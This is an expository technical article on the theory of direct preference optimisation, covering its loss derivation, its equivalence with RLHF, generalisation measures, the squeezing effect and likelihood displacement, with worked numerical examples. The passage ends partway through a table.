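# Learning dynamics and generalisation in direct preference optimisation: what the theory shows and how far it applies

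## The DPO objective and what a guarantee about it can mean

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model judged better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single supervised loss. Theoretical work on DPO studies how this training changes the model's probabilities, where the changes lead, and whether what a model learns from one set of comparisons holds for others. Whether it holds can depend on which reasonable test is used.

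### Policies, pairs and rewards

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities it gives each token (a word or a piece of one), given the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers call this distribution over responses a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer (a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of about 0.00003), so theorists usually work with logarithms and ratios.

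A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date, and the rater preferred that answer. The label records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much.

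To get numbers out of such labels, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x,y), and that

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds that y⁺ wins equal the reward gap, so a gap of 0 means even odds and a gap of 1 means that y⁺ wins about 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

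The first stage of RLHF fits r to the labels by maximum likelihood, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The second stage looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

with the expectation over responses drawn from π. Here π_ref is the reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the supervised fine-tuned one from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they drift apart. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Without that price, the policy could wander off to responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

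### From the optimal policy to the loss

This second-stage problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, write out the KL term and take −β outside the sum:

−β · Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), makes it one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

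The objective is then −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that is exponential in its reward. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by e, or about 2.7.

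Knowing the formula does not help much by itself, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(x,y) = β · log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. In the difference, log Z(x) cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human preference through two policies and nothing else. Replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ (θ stands for its parameters), and maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

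L(θ) = −E[ log σ(m) ], with m = β · log [ π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β · log [ π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ].

Each term in m is the implicit reward of one response, and their difference, m, is the reward margin. So DPO is still reward modelling, but it uses the language model's own log-probability ratios instead of a separate scorer.

The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and the chain rule then gives the gradient:

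∇L = −β · E[ σ(−m) · ( ∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x) ) ].

A descent step therefore moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of y⁺ minus that of y⁻. The weight σ(−m) is the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong outcome of the comparison. (The original paper's appendix gives the margin inside this weight the wrong sign; the main text has it right.) The weight is near 1 when the margin is strongly negative and near 0 when it is large and positive, so pairs that the implicit reward already orders well contribute little. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make a model degenerate, and they show a summary that breaks down into repetitions of the word "when".

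At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight one half, including pairs for which the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. When β is small, the weight falls slowly as the probability of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities must grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, to produce a margin of 1, and the weight is then still 0.27.

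### One pair in numbers

Let β be 0.1, the default in the original paper. Suppose the reference policy gives y⁺ probability 0.02 and y⁻ probability 0.04, and after some training the model gives them 0.01 and 0.005. Real responses of any length have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation uses only the ratios. The implicit reward of y⁺ is 0.1·log(0.01/0.02) = −0.069, and that of y⁻ is 0.1·log(0.005/0.04) = −0.208. The margin is therefore 0.139, and the loss on this pair has fallen from log 2 = 0.693 to 0.626.

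Both responses became less likely. The preferred one lost half its probability and the rejected one seven-eighths, and the loss registers only that the second fall was steeper. When the preferred response loses probability while the loss improves, researchers speak of likelihood displacement. Some other models that training might produce from the same reference policy make the point more generally:

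| Model | y⁺ | y⁻ | All other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A (the example) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.139 | 0.626 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.139 | 0.626 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.029 | 0.679 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.995 | −0.069 | 0.728 |

Models A and B have the same loss on this pair, even though B gives the preferred response four times the probability that A does. The loss depends only on the margin, and multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the margin.

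### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. Part of their argument is their first theorem, which is that if π_ref gives every response a positive probability, then any reward function can be written as β·log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. The theorem places no restriction on π.

Suppose y⁺ would win a fraction p of repeated comparisons with y⁻. The expected loss on the pair is −p·log σ(m) − (1−p)·log σ(−m), which is lowest where σ(m) = p, at a margin of log(p/(1−p)). Under Bradley–Terry, this margin equals the true reward gap, and a policy whose margins all equal the true reward gaps is π*. Each margin therefore corresponds to a predicted win rate, and Model A's margin of 0.139 corresponds to 53.5% of raters choosing y⁺. If the real share is 60%, the target margin is 0.405,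 and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy makes y⁺ about 29 times as likely as y⁻, whereas the reference policy makes it half as likely.

Two later results state the claim more carefully. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optima if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the best DPO policy lies within the model's reach, and both optimisations are exact. This is true however few comparisons there are and however badly they represent the possible responses, so both methods could be wrong in the same way. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that both methods reach the true optimum π* under stronger assumptions: unlimited comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy, and model classes that contain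 the true reward and the optimal policy.

The useful form of the claim, that minimising the DPO loss yields the policy RLHF would find with the true reward, therefore requires four conditions.

1. Bradley–Terry preferences. Some score for each response must account for all the win rates at once. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) identifies this replacement of pairwise preferences by single scores as an approximation that DPO inherits from RLHF, and cyclic preferences are the obvious way for it to fail.
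2. Realisability. The model in training must be able to express π* exactly. When it cannot, DPO may do real damage: *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) has a case with three responses in which the best one ends up the least likely, because one pair dominates the data.
3. Data on all relevant responses. If good responses never appear in the comparisons, the loss has no explicit gradient towards them, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out. Unlimited sampling from a reference policy that gives everything positive probability removes the problem on paper. Real datasets are finite and often off-policy, meaning that the responses came from somewhere other than the model in training. On-policy data are responses sampled from that model itself.
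4. Exact minimisation. The KL penalty shaped the formula for π*, but no KL term appears in the DPO loss. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that the constraint therefore binds only at the optimal solution and not on the way there.

The last item matters because actual runs stop well short of the minimum, so a theorem about the minimum is of little use for describing them. To describe the path training takes as well, theorists usually study gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. In this limit, a differential equation describes training. Their other main tool is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entries are the inner products between a model's gradients on pairs of inputs. A large entry means that training on one input strongly changes the output on the other.

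Even the exact optimum may not make y⁺ more likely than y⁻. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, showed that at the shared optimum the probability ratio of y⁺ to y⁻ equals the reference ratio times (p/(1−p))^(1/β). In the worked example the reference ratio is one half. With p = 0.6 and β = 1, the optimal ratio is 0.75, so the rejected response remains more likely. With β = 0.1, any p above about 0.517 makes the preferred response more likely.

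In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about ranking, but also claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the optimum ranks every preferred response first. This claim seems mistaken. The substitution behind the DPO loss is an identity that holds for any ranking, and when labels follow Bradley–Terry, the loss has its minimum at π*, however π* ranks the responses. Their description of DPO as always increasing margins applies instead when y⁺ wins every comparison and no finite margin minimises the loss.

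### Three meanings of generalisation

A guarantee that DPO "generalises" might refer to any of three quantities.

Margin accuracy, the share of new comparisons with a positive reward margin, is the closest of the three to the loss. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as logistic prediction of which response wins a comparison and applies a standard bound, under which margin accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. The excess loss is the amount by which the expected loss exceeds the lowest that any predictor could reach. Because of the square root, a tight guarantee requires a very small excess loss. An excess of 0.02 guarantees only that accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the best, and guaranteeing 2 points requires an excess of 0.0002.

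Ranking accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the model gives y⁺ the higher probability. It does not use a reference policy. Chen and colleagues consider it the more practical measure because people sample responses from the model, not from its ratio to a reference.

The third quantity is the quality of the text the model generates. Evaluators usually estimate it by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. In the original DPO experiments on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time.

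The table shows that the margin and the ranking can disagree. Model C has a positive margin but still ranks the rejected response first. Chen and colleagues give the exact threshold for the loss on a pair. The ranking is correct only once the loss falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the log of the reference policy's ratio of y⁻ to y⁺. Here the threshold is 0.659, and Model A's loss is below it but Model C's is not. A correct ranking can also have a negative margin, but only if the reference policy already ranks the pair correctly. For example, if the reference policy gives y⁺ a probability of 0.04 and y⁻ a probability of 0.02, and training moves these to 0.03 and 0.02, the ranking is still correct but the margin is negative.

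Neither the margin nor the ranking determines how good a model's text is. Model A gets both right, yet it generates one of these two responses only 1.5% of the time. The 4.5 points of probability that they lost went to other responses. The loss on this pair is 0.626 whether those other responses are excellent or gibberish, so it doesn't show whether the model improved or got worse. Model D gets both the margin and the ranking wrong, but it could still produce the best text of any model in the table if most of its remaining 99.5% of probability is on a response better than either of the two in the pair.

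Measurements on trained models support this, though most of them are a few years old. Chen and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and early 2024 and found ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of one validation set correctly, where the optimal policy would typically reach about 99%. Length explains some of the gap, since preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. Correcting for length raised the accuracy to 54%. Most of the remaining gap seems to arise because training ends far from the optimum. When the team trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it had learned to rank correctly fewer than a tenth of the training pairs it initially misranked by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point.

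Margin accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons can be poor too. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters was higher for the right response in 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. An explicit reward model built on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 68%. The two models were trained differently, so the gap is not a clean test of DPO against reward modelling.

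The strongest evidence against inferring quality from the loss also comes from Chen and colleagues. They followed the same 2.8-billion-parameter model through a DPO run and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate began to fall while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out comparisons was still falling at that stage, so a correct guarantee about that loss would not have revealed the drop in win rate.

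## How one training step spreads to other responses

A gradient step on one preference pair changes parameters that the model uses for every response, so it also changes the probability of responses that no rater compared. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) traces how a single update on one example changes the model's prediction on another, and splits that change into three factors.

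### Three factors in a single update

Take a model that chooses one of V possible outputs. For each input it computes a score for every output, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, π_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Suppose the model takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, on a training input x_u. For any other input x_o, Ren and Sutherland prove that

Δ log π(·|x_o) = −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u) + terms of order η².

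The residual G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example x_u. In ordinary supervised training, it equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct output and 0 elsewhere, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. K is the neural tangent kernel, here a V × V matrix that converts the gradient at x_u into a change in the logits of x_o.

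The last factor, A = I − 1πᵀ, depends only on the current predictions for x_o. Multiplying by A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. To first order, an output gains probability only if its logit change is greater than that average.

In handwritten digit recognition, for example, a 4 looks like a 9, and a network's gradients on the two are similar. A training step that teaches the network to recognise a 4 therefore also raises the probability of "4" on images of a 9. The same step changes very little on digits that look nothing like a 4.

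A language model computes a separate softmax over the vocabulary at each token position, based on the prompt and the tokens before that position. A training step therefore changes the prediction at one position of an observed response by a sum of contributions, one from each position of the trained response.

DPO trains on two responses at once, which gives two kernels and two residuals:

Δ log π ≈ −η · A · [ K(o,u⁺) · G⁺ − K(o,u⁻) · G⁻ ],

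G⁺ = β(1−a) · ( π(·|u⁺) − e⁺ ), G⁻ = β(1−a) · ( π(·|u⁻) − e⁻ ).

Here o is the observed response with its prompt, u⁺ and u⁻ are the training prompt with y⁺ and y⁻ respectively, and e⁺ and e⁻ mark the tokens that actually occur in them. The number a is σ(m), so 1−a is the weight σ(−m) from the DPO gradient. Ren and Sutherland describe a as a per-token value, but the loss applies σ once to the margin of the whole pair, so a is the same for every token in both responses.

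The coefficient β enters the common factor twice, as a multiplier and through the margin m = βd, where d is the growth since the reference policy in the log of the probability ratio of y⁺ to y⁻. The factor is therefore β·σ(−βd). When d is negative, meaning the model separates the pair less well than the reference policy did, a larger β always strengthens the push. Once the margin passes about 1.28, a larger β weakens the push, which would hold the model near the reference policy. Ren and Sutherland place this change slightly earlier, as soon as the margin is positive. At d = 0, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the factor from 0.05 to 0.25, while at d = 10 the same change cuts it from 0.027 to 0.003.

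### Adding up many steps

The decomposition applies to one training step at a time. To draw conclusions about a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable during training. This is weaker than the common theoretical assumption that the kernel does not change at all.

They checked it directly on a small image network, using 20 images of each digit and computing the kernel over 1,000 passes through the data. After about 30 messy passes, the ranking of how strongly the digits influenced one another stayed fairly stable, although the size of the kernel still changed a lot.

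Calculating the full kernel for a language model requires too much computation, so Ren and Sutherland divided the observed changes in log-probability by the sizes of A and G, which gives a lower bound on the size of the kernel. This bound stayed fairly steady for each type of response under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A steady lower bound does not guarantee a steady kernel, so the assumption that the kernel is steady has weaker support for language models, the most important case.

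### The squeezing effect

The minus sign in front of G⁻ makes DPO push the model away from y⁻, and in a softmax model such a push has side effects. To isolate them, take a single softmax and let only the final linear layer learn, so that K is a positive number times the identity matrix. A step away from output y then changes the logits by

Δz = s · (p − e_y),

where p holds the current probabilities and s > 0 combines the learning rate with the size of the input features. The logit of y falls by s(1 − p_y). Every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its output already has. The new probabilities are

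p_i′ = p_i · e^(s·p_i) / N for i ≠ y, and p_y′ = p_y · e^(−s(1−p_y)) / N,

where N makes them sum to one. N is also the average of the exponential factors, weighted by p. Output y has the smallest factor, so it must lose probability. The most likely of the other outputs has the largest factor, so it must gain. Any other output gains only if its own factor exceeds N, which for a small step means

p_i > Σ_j p_j² − p_y.

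When all outputs are equally likely, the threshold is zero and every output except y gains probability. When one output dominates, the sum of squared probabilities is close to the square of that output's probability, and usually no other output exceeds the threshold. A smaller p_y raises the threshold. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration of probability on the dominant output the squeezing effect.

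Suppose a model has four outputs with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and let s = 1. The table shows the result of pushing down different outputs.

| Output pushed down | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| First | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

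Pushing down the fourth output lowers its probability by only 0.008, yet the first output gains 0.103. The other 0.095 comes from the second and third outputs, which the update did not target. If the update targets the second output instead, the first gains even more, but about four-fifths of the gain comes from the target itself. For a fixed starting distribution and step size, the formula implies that the top output gains less when the penalised output is less likely, provided the penalised output is not itself the top one. Ren and Sutherland list the opposite trend. Untargeted outputs do lose more when the penalised output is less likely.

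This derivation leaves out the push towards y⁺. At the first token where the two responses differ, they share the same context, so the two p terms cancel and the combined logit change is s · (e⁺ − e⁻). If the second output is preferred and the fourth rejected, a unit step gives probabilities of about (0.52, 0.41, 0.07, 0.003), so the preferred output's probability doubles and the most likely output's probability falls. Squeezing can dominate only at later tokens, where the two responses have different prefixes. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

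The table also illustrates their explanation of why on-policy rejected responses do less damage. A response the model has just sampled consists mostly of high-probability tokens. Pushing those down changes the untargeted outputs comparatively little, as in the last two rows. Off-policy rejected responses contain more low-probability tokens, as in the row for the fourth output. The push on such a token does not weaken as the token becomes less likely, because its residual, 1 − p_y, approaches 1. Only the shared factor β(1−a) can weaken the push.

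A simulation with 50 outputs, seven of them likely, showed the same contrast. When Ren and Sutherland pushed down the most likely output, its probability went to three others in the likely group. When they pushed down an output with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely output gained probability and all the others lost it, including the rest of the likely group. They did not track on-policy DPO in language models, because its responses change from round to round. Theorems on the choice of sampler rest on different arguments.

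### What rose and fell in language models

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion, all released in 2023 or early 2024. Each training set contained 5,000 examples from one of two widely used preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they assembled 14 types of response and measured the average log-probability of each type every 25 updates.

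| Response tracked | Supervised fine-tuning on y⁺ | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Rises throughout | Falls, in some models after an initial rise |
| Rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than the preferred response |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred response | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall faster than the original |
| Preferred response to another training prompt | Rises, but more slowly | Falls |
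| Unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls |
| Scrambled words | Fall from the start | Fall |
| Most likely token at each position | Rises | Rises faster |

The supervised results fit the three factors well. Training on y⁺ at first also raises the probability of other fluent English, because the kernel between the two is large. As the model learns y⁺, the residual shrinks and this effect weakens. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of the other fluent text then begins to fall. Scrambled words have little in common with y⁺, so their probability doesn't get the initial increase.

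Training a model on a good answer to one question also keeps raising the probability that it gives that answer to a different question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this causes one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers with facts or phrases from an unrelated training example.

The kernel account also fits the relative speeds at which responses lost probability under DPO. Rephrasings of y⁺ lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of y⁻, although the model was trained on neither. But similarity to y⁻ cannot easily explain why even unrelated sentences lost probability so quickly.

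To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland took each preferred response and summed the log-probabilities of the model's top choice for the next token at every position. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data) of DPO. By comparison, the log-probability of y⁺ rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. The rise in the sum shows that the next-token distributions became much more peaked, as squeezing predicts. However, the sum is not the log-probability of any text the model would generate, because the context at every position comes from y⁺. Ren and Sutherland think the peaked distributions could also explain why models repeat phrases after too much DPO.

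Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made response probabilities fall more steeply. This also fits the theory, because longer fine-tuning leaves the model with a more peaked distribution and less probability on the rejected response y⁻.

A more direct test makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland trained the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model with two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on both y⁺ and y⁻, then ordinary DPO. They compared this method with the usual pipeline on 1,000 test prompts, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku as judges. Before DPO, the new model was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons under each judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% under GPT-3.5 and 60% under Claude. The probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly than in the usual pipeline, and the most likely tokens ended with less probability.

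This is good evidence that the starting probability of y⁻ matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of squeezing. Adding the rejected responses doubled the supervised training set, so the two models also differed in how much training they received. The win rates may also understate the new method's benefit, because they leave out degenerate responses, which were less common with that method.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, later extended the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled responses to a prompt against each other. He says the experimental support is limited to medium-sized datasets and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

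### Curvature and weaker negative gradients

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the same simplified softmax model but followed the whole residual vector p − e_y. They split it into components along the directions in which the loss has different curvature. For a component e_k in a direction with curvature λ_k, one step gives

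e_k′ ≈ (1 − η·μ·λ_k) · e_k,

where μ is the squared length of the feature vector. A step towards an output shrinks every component. They represent a step away from an output by a negative η, which makes every component grow, fastest where the curvature is highest.

Luo and colleagues call this growth the source of the squeezing effect, but it looks more like the same effect described in different coordinates. In the four-output example, the direction of highest curvature raises the first output and lowers the other three, mainly the second. Luo and colleagues also treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as synonyms, although squeezing is only one mechanism that can cause displacement. Similar embeddings of the two responses can also cause it.

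The new coordinates suggest sharpness-aware minimisation as a remedy. This method computes each gradient after moving the parameters a small distance ρ, usually in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In the equation above, this adds a term proportional to ρ·λ_k² to the curvature. When η is negative, a positive ρ speeds up the unwanted growth and a negative ρ slows it, so ρ should have the same sign as η. Ordinary DPO code puts the minus sign in the loss and keeps the learning rate positive, so ρ should be positive there.

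Luo and colleagues displaced only the output layer, which added 2–3% to training time. On Pythia-2.8B, the win rate against the supervised model rose from 70.5% to 72.3% in dialogue and from 84.2% to 89.6% in summarisation. The dialogue gain depended on tuning ρ, because two of the three values they tried gave slightly lower win rates than plain DPO.

They also trained Gemma-2B-IT on its own responses to harmful requests. DPO lowered its refusal rate on test prompts from 72.3% to 70.8%, while the modified version raised it to 75.4%. The drop under plain DPO shows that on-policy data do not remove every such problem.

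Another approach directly reduces the push on unlikely rejected responses. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) multiplied the log-ratio of y⁻ by a weight that approaches zero when the model already gives its tokens low probability. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, to caption images. After plain DPO on easy examples, the most likely token often had over 80% of the probability, compared with 50–60% with their method. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widened from 0.12 to 0.25 under plain DPO but stayed at 0.08–0.10 with their method. So the peaked distributions expected from squeezing also appear in a model more than 20 times as large as any that Ren and Sutherland tested.

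The performance gains are less informative about the mechanism. The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 136.9 for plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the adaptive weight, yet replacing it with a constant lowered the score by only 1.1 points, whereas removing their modified supervised stage lowered it by 5.0. They say this stage prevents rejected captions from becoming too unlikely, but the loss they print penalises the model when those captions are too likely.

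### From one step to a whole run

None of this shows that negative gradients determine where a DPO run ends up. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested that idea by collecting the final model's responses to held-out prompts, which they called endpoints. At earlier checkpoints, they took the inner product of the DPO loss gradient and the gradient of a supervised loss on the endpoints. A positive value means that a small DPO step makes the final model's responses more likely. Because the DPO gradient is the sum of a term that pushes towards y⁺ and a term that pushes away from y⁻, they could also score each term separately.

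For Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the full DPO gradient pointed towards the endpoints at every checkpoint tested. On prompts like those in training, most of this effect came from the push towards y⁺, and the push away from y⁻ had no clear effect in that direction. On prompts from a different dataset, the push towards y⁺ contributed most early in the run, while the push away from y⁻ opposed it. Later in the run, this pattern reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal, as did a single run of on-policy DPO.

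An opposing push was not necessarily harmful. Removing the negative part early in training or the positive part late in training lowered win rates. A schedule that gradually shifted emphasis from the positive to the negative part beat standard DPO on all three models tested. On Llama3-8B, alternative schedules won 70–78% of comparisons with the supervised model, while standard DPO won 67%.

Wang and colleagues accept the squeezing result for a single negative update, but argue that extending it to DPO as a whole can be misleading. Squeezing describes how one push away from y⁻ redistributes probability at a given moment, while endpoint alignment concerns whether the combined update favours the responses the model eventually gives. The two findings are compatible because the full gradient could point steadily towards those responses even if they were repetitive and y⁺ was losing probability.

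The alignment result is evidence against the stronger claim that squeezing supplies most of the probability that the final responses gain. If it did, the push away from y⁻ should favour those responses through most of the run, but Wang and colleagues found no clear sign of this on familiar prompts. The test is indirect, though, because squeezing favours whichever responses are most likely at the time, and early in training these may differ from what the final model produces.

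## Why the preferred response can lose probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training set. The paper calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

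Many teams have seen the preferred response lose probability during DPO training, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on the problem. Different researchers have blamed models with too little capacity, interference between training pairs, responses with many tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. The squeezing effect is another possible explanation, but it describes only the push away from y⁻, and DPO also pushes towards y⁺ in the same step.

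### The condition for a fall

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of log π_θ(y⁺|x) and log π_θ(y⁻|x). A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so

Δ log π(y⁺|x) ≈ η·β·σ(−m) · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ ),

Δ log π(y⁻|x) ≈ η·β·σ(−m) · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² ).

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on these two equations. The preferred response loses probability when the overlap ρ = g⁺·g⁻ / ‖g⁺‖² is greater than 1. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so this can happen only if the rejected response's gradient, g⁻, is longer than the preferred response's gradient, g⁺, however similar the two responses are.

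Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between the two log-probabilities grows in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. Jian and colleagues mistakenly claim the same for the gap between the probabilities themselves. If the probability of y⁺ falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and that of y⁻ falls from 0.01 to 0.005, their ratio rises from 60 to 108 while their difference shrinks from 0.59 to 0.535.

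The overlap can change during a run. When Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the preferred response slowly gained probability and then lost it, and ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ went from positive to negative. The rejected response lost probability throughout.

### Why displacement needs shared parameters

Take one prompt, two single-token responses, and a model in which every logit is a free parameter. As at the first token where two longer responses differ, the softmax terms in the two residuals cancel, so the step raises the logit of y⁺ by some amount s, lowers that of y⁻ by s, and leaves all the others alone. The new probability of y⁺ is

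π⁺ · e^s / N, with N = π⁺·e^s + π⁻·e^(−s) + (1 − π⁺ − π⁻).

N is a weighted average of e^s, e^(−s) and 1, so it cannot exceed e^s. The preferred token therefore never loses probability, whatever the step size.

Razin and colleagues proved the corresponding result under gradient flow for a model that trains only its output layer. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect in the same simplified model. Squeezing alone cannot produce displacement there, because the push towards y⁺ always outweighs it.

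This also holds for longer responses if the model has separate free logits for every prefix. The upward and downward pushes cancel while the two responses share a prefix, and the calculation above applies at the first token where they differ. After that, each prefix belongs to only one response, so the later tokens of y⁺ receive only an upward push. Displacement therefore requires the model to share parameters between tokens or contexts, as every real language model does.

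### How similar tokens can favour their opposite

A language model turns the prompt and any preceding tokens into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector W_z, the unembedding, and its logit is the inner product W_z·h. Razin and colleagues treat all these vectors as free parameters and ignore the network that computes h. Under gradient flow on one pair of single-token responses, their theorem can be written compactly as

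d/dt log π(y⁺|x) = β·σ(−m) · [ (W⁺ − W̄)·(W⁺ − W⁻) + (1 − π⁺ + π⁻)·‖h‖² ],

where W⁺ and W⁻ are the unembeddings of the two tokens and W̄ is the average unembedding, weighted by the current probabilities. The first term comes from the movement of h. The second comes from the movement of the unembeddings and is never negative, which matches the free-logit result.

The first term can be negative. It is lower when W⁺ and W⁻ point in similar directions, and when other likely tokens align with W⁺ − W⁻. The direction of W⁺ − W⁻ also determines which other tokens gain most. If the two tokens are near-synonyms, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and what remains may have little to do with the meaning of y⁺. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it.

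A two-dimensional example shows how a response with the opposite meaning can gain probability. Suppose the rater prefers "No" to "Never", so that h moves along the difference between their vectors, (1, 0) − (2, −0.5) = (−1, 0.5).

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (1, 0) | (2, −0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change in logit when h moves | −1 | −2.25 | +1 |
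| Change in log-probability when h moves | −0.15 | −1.40 | +1.85 |
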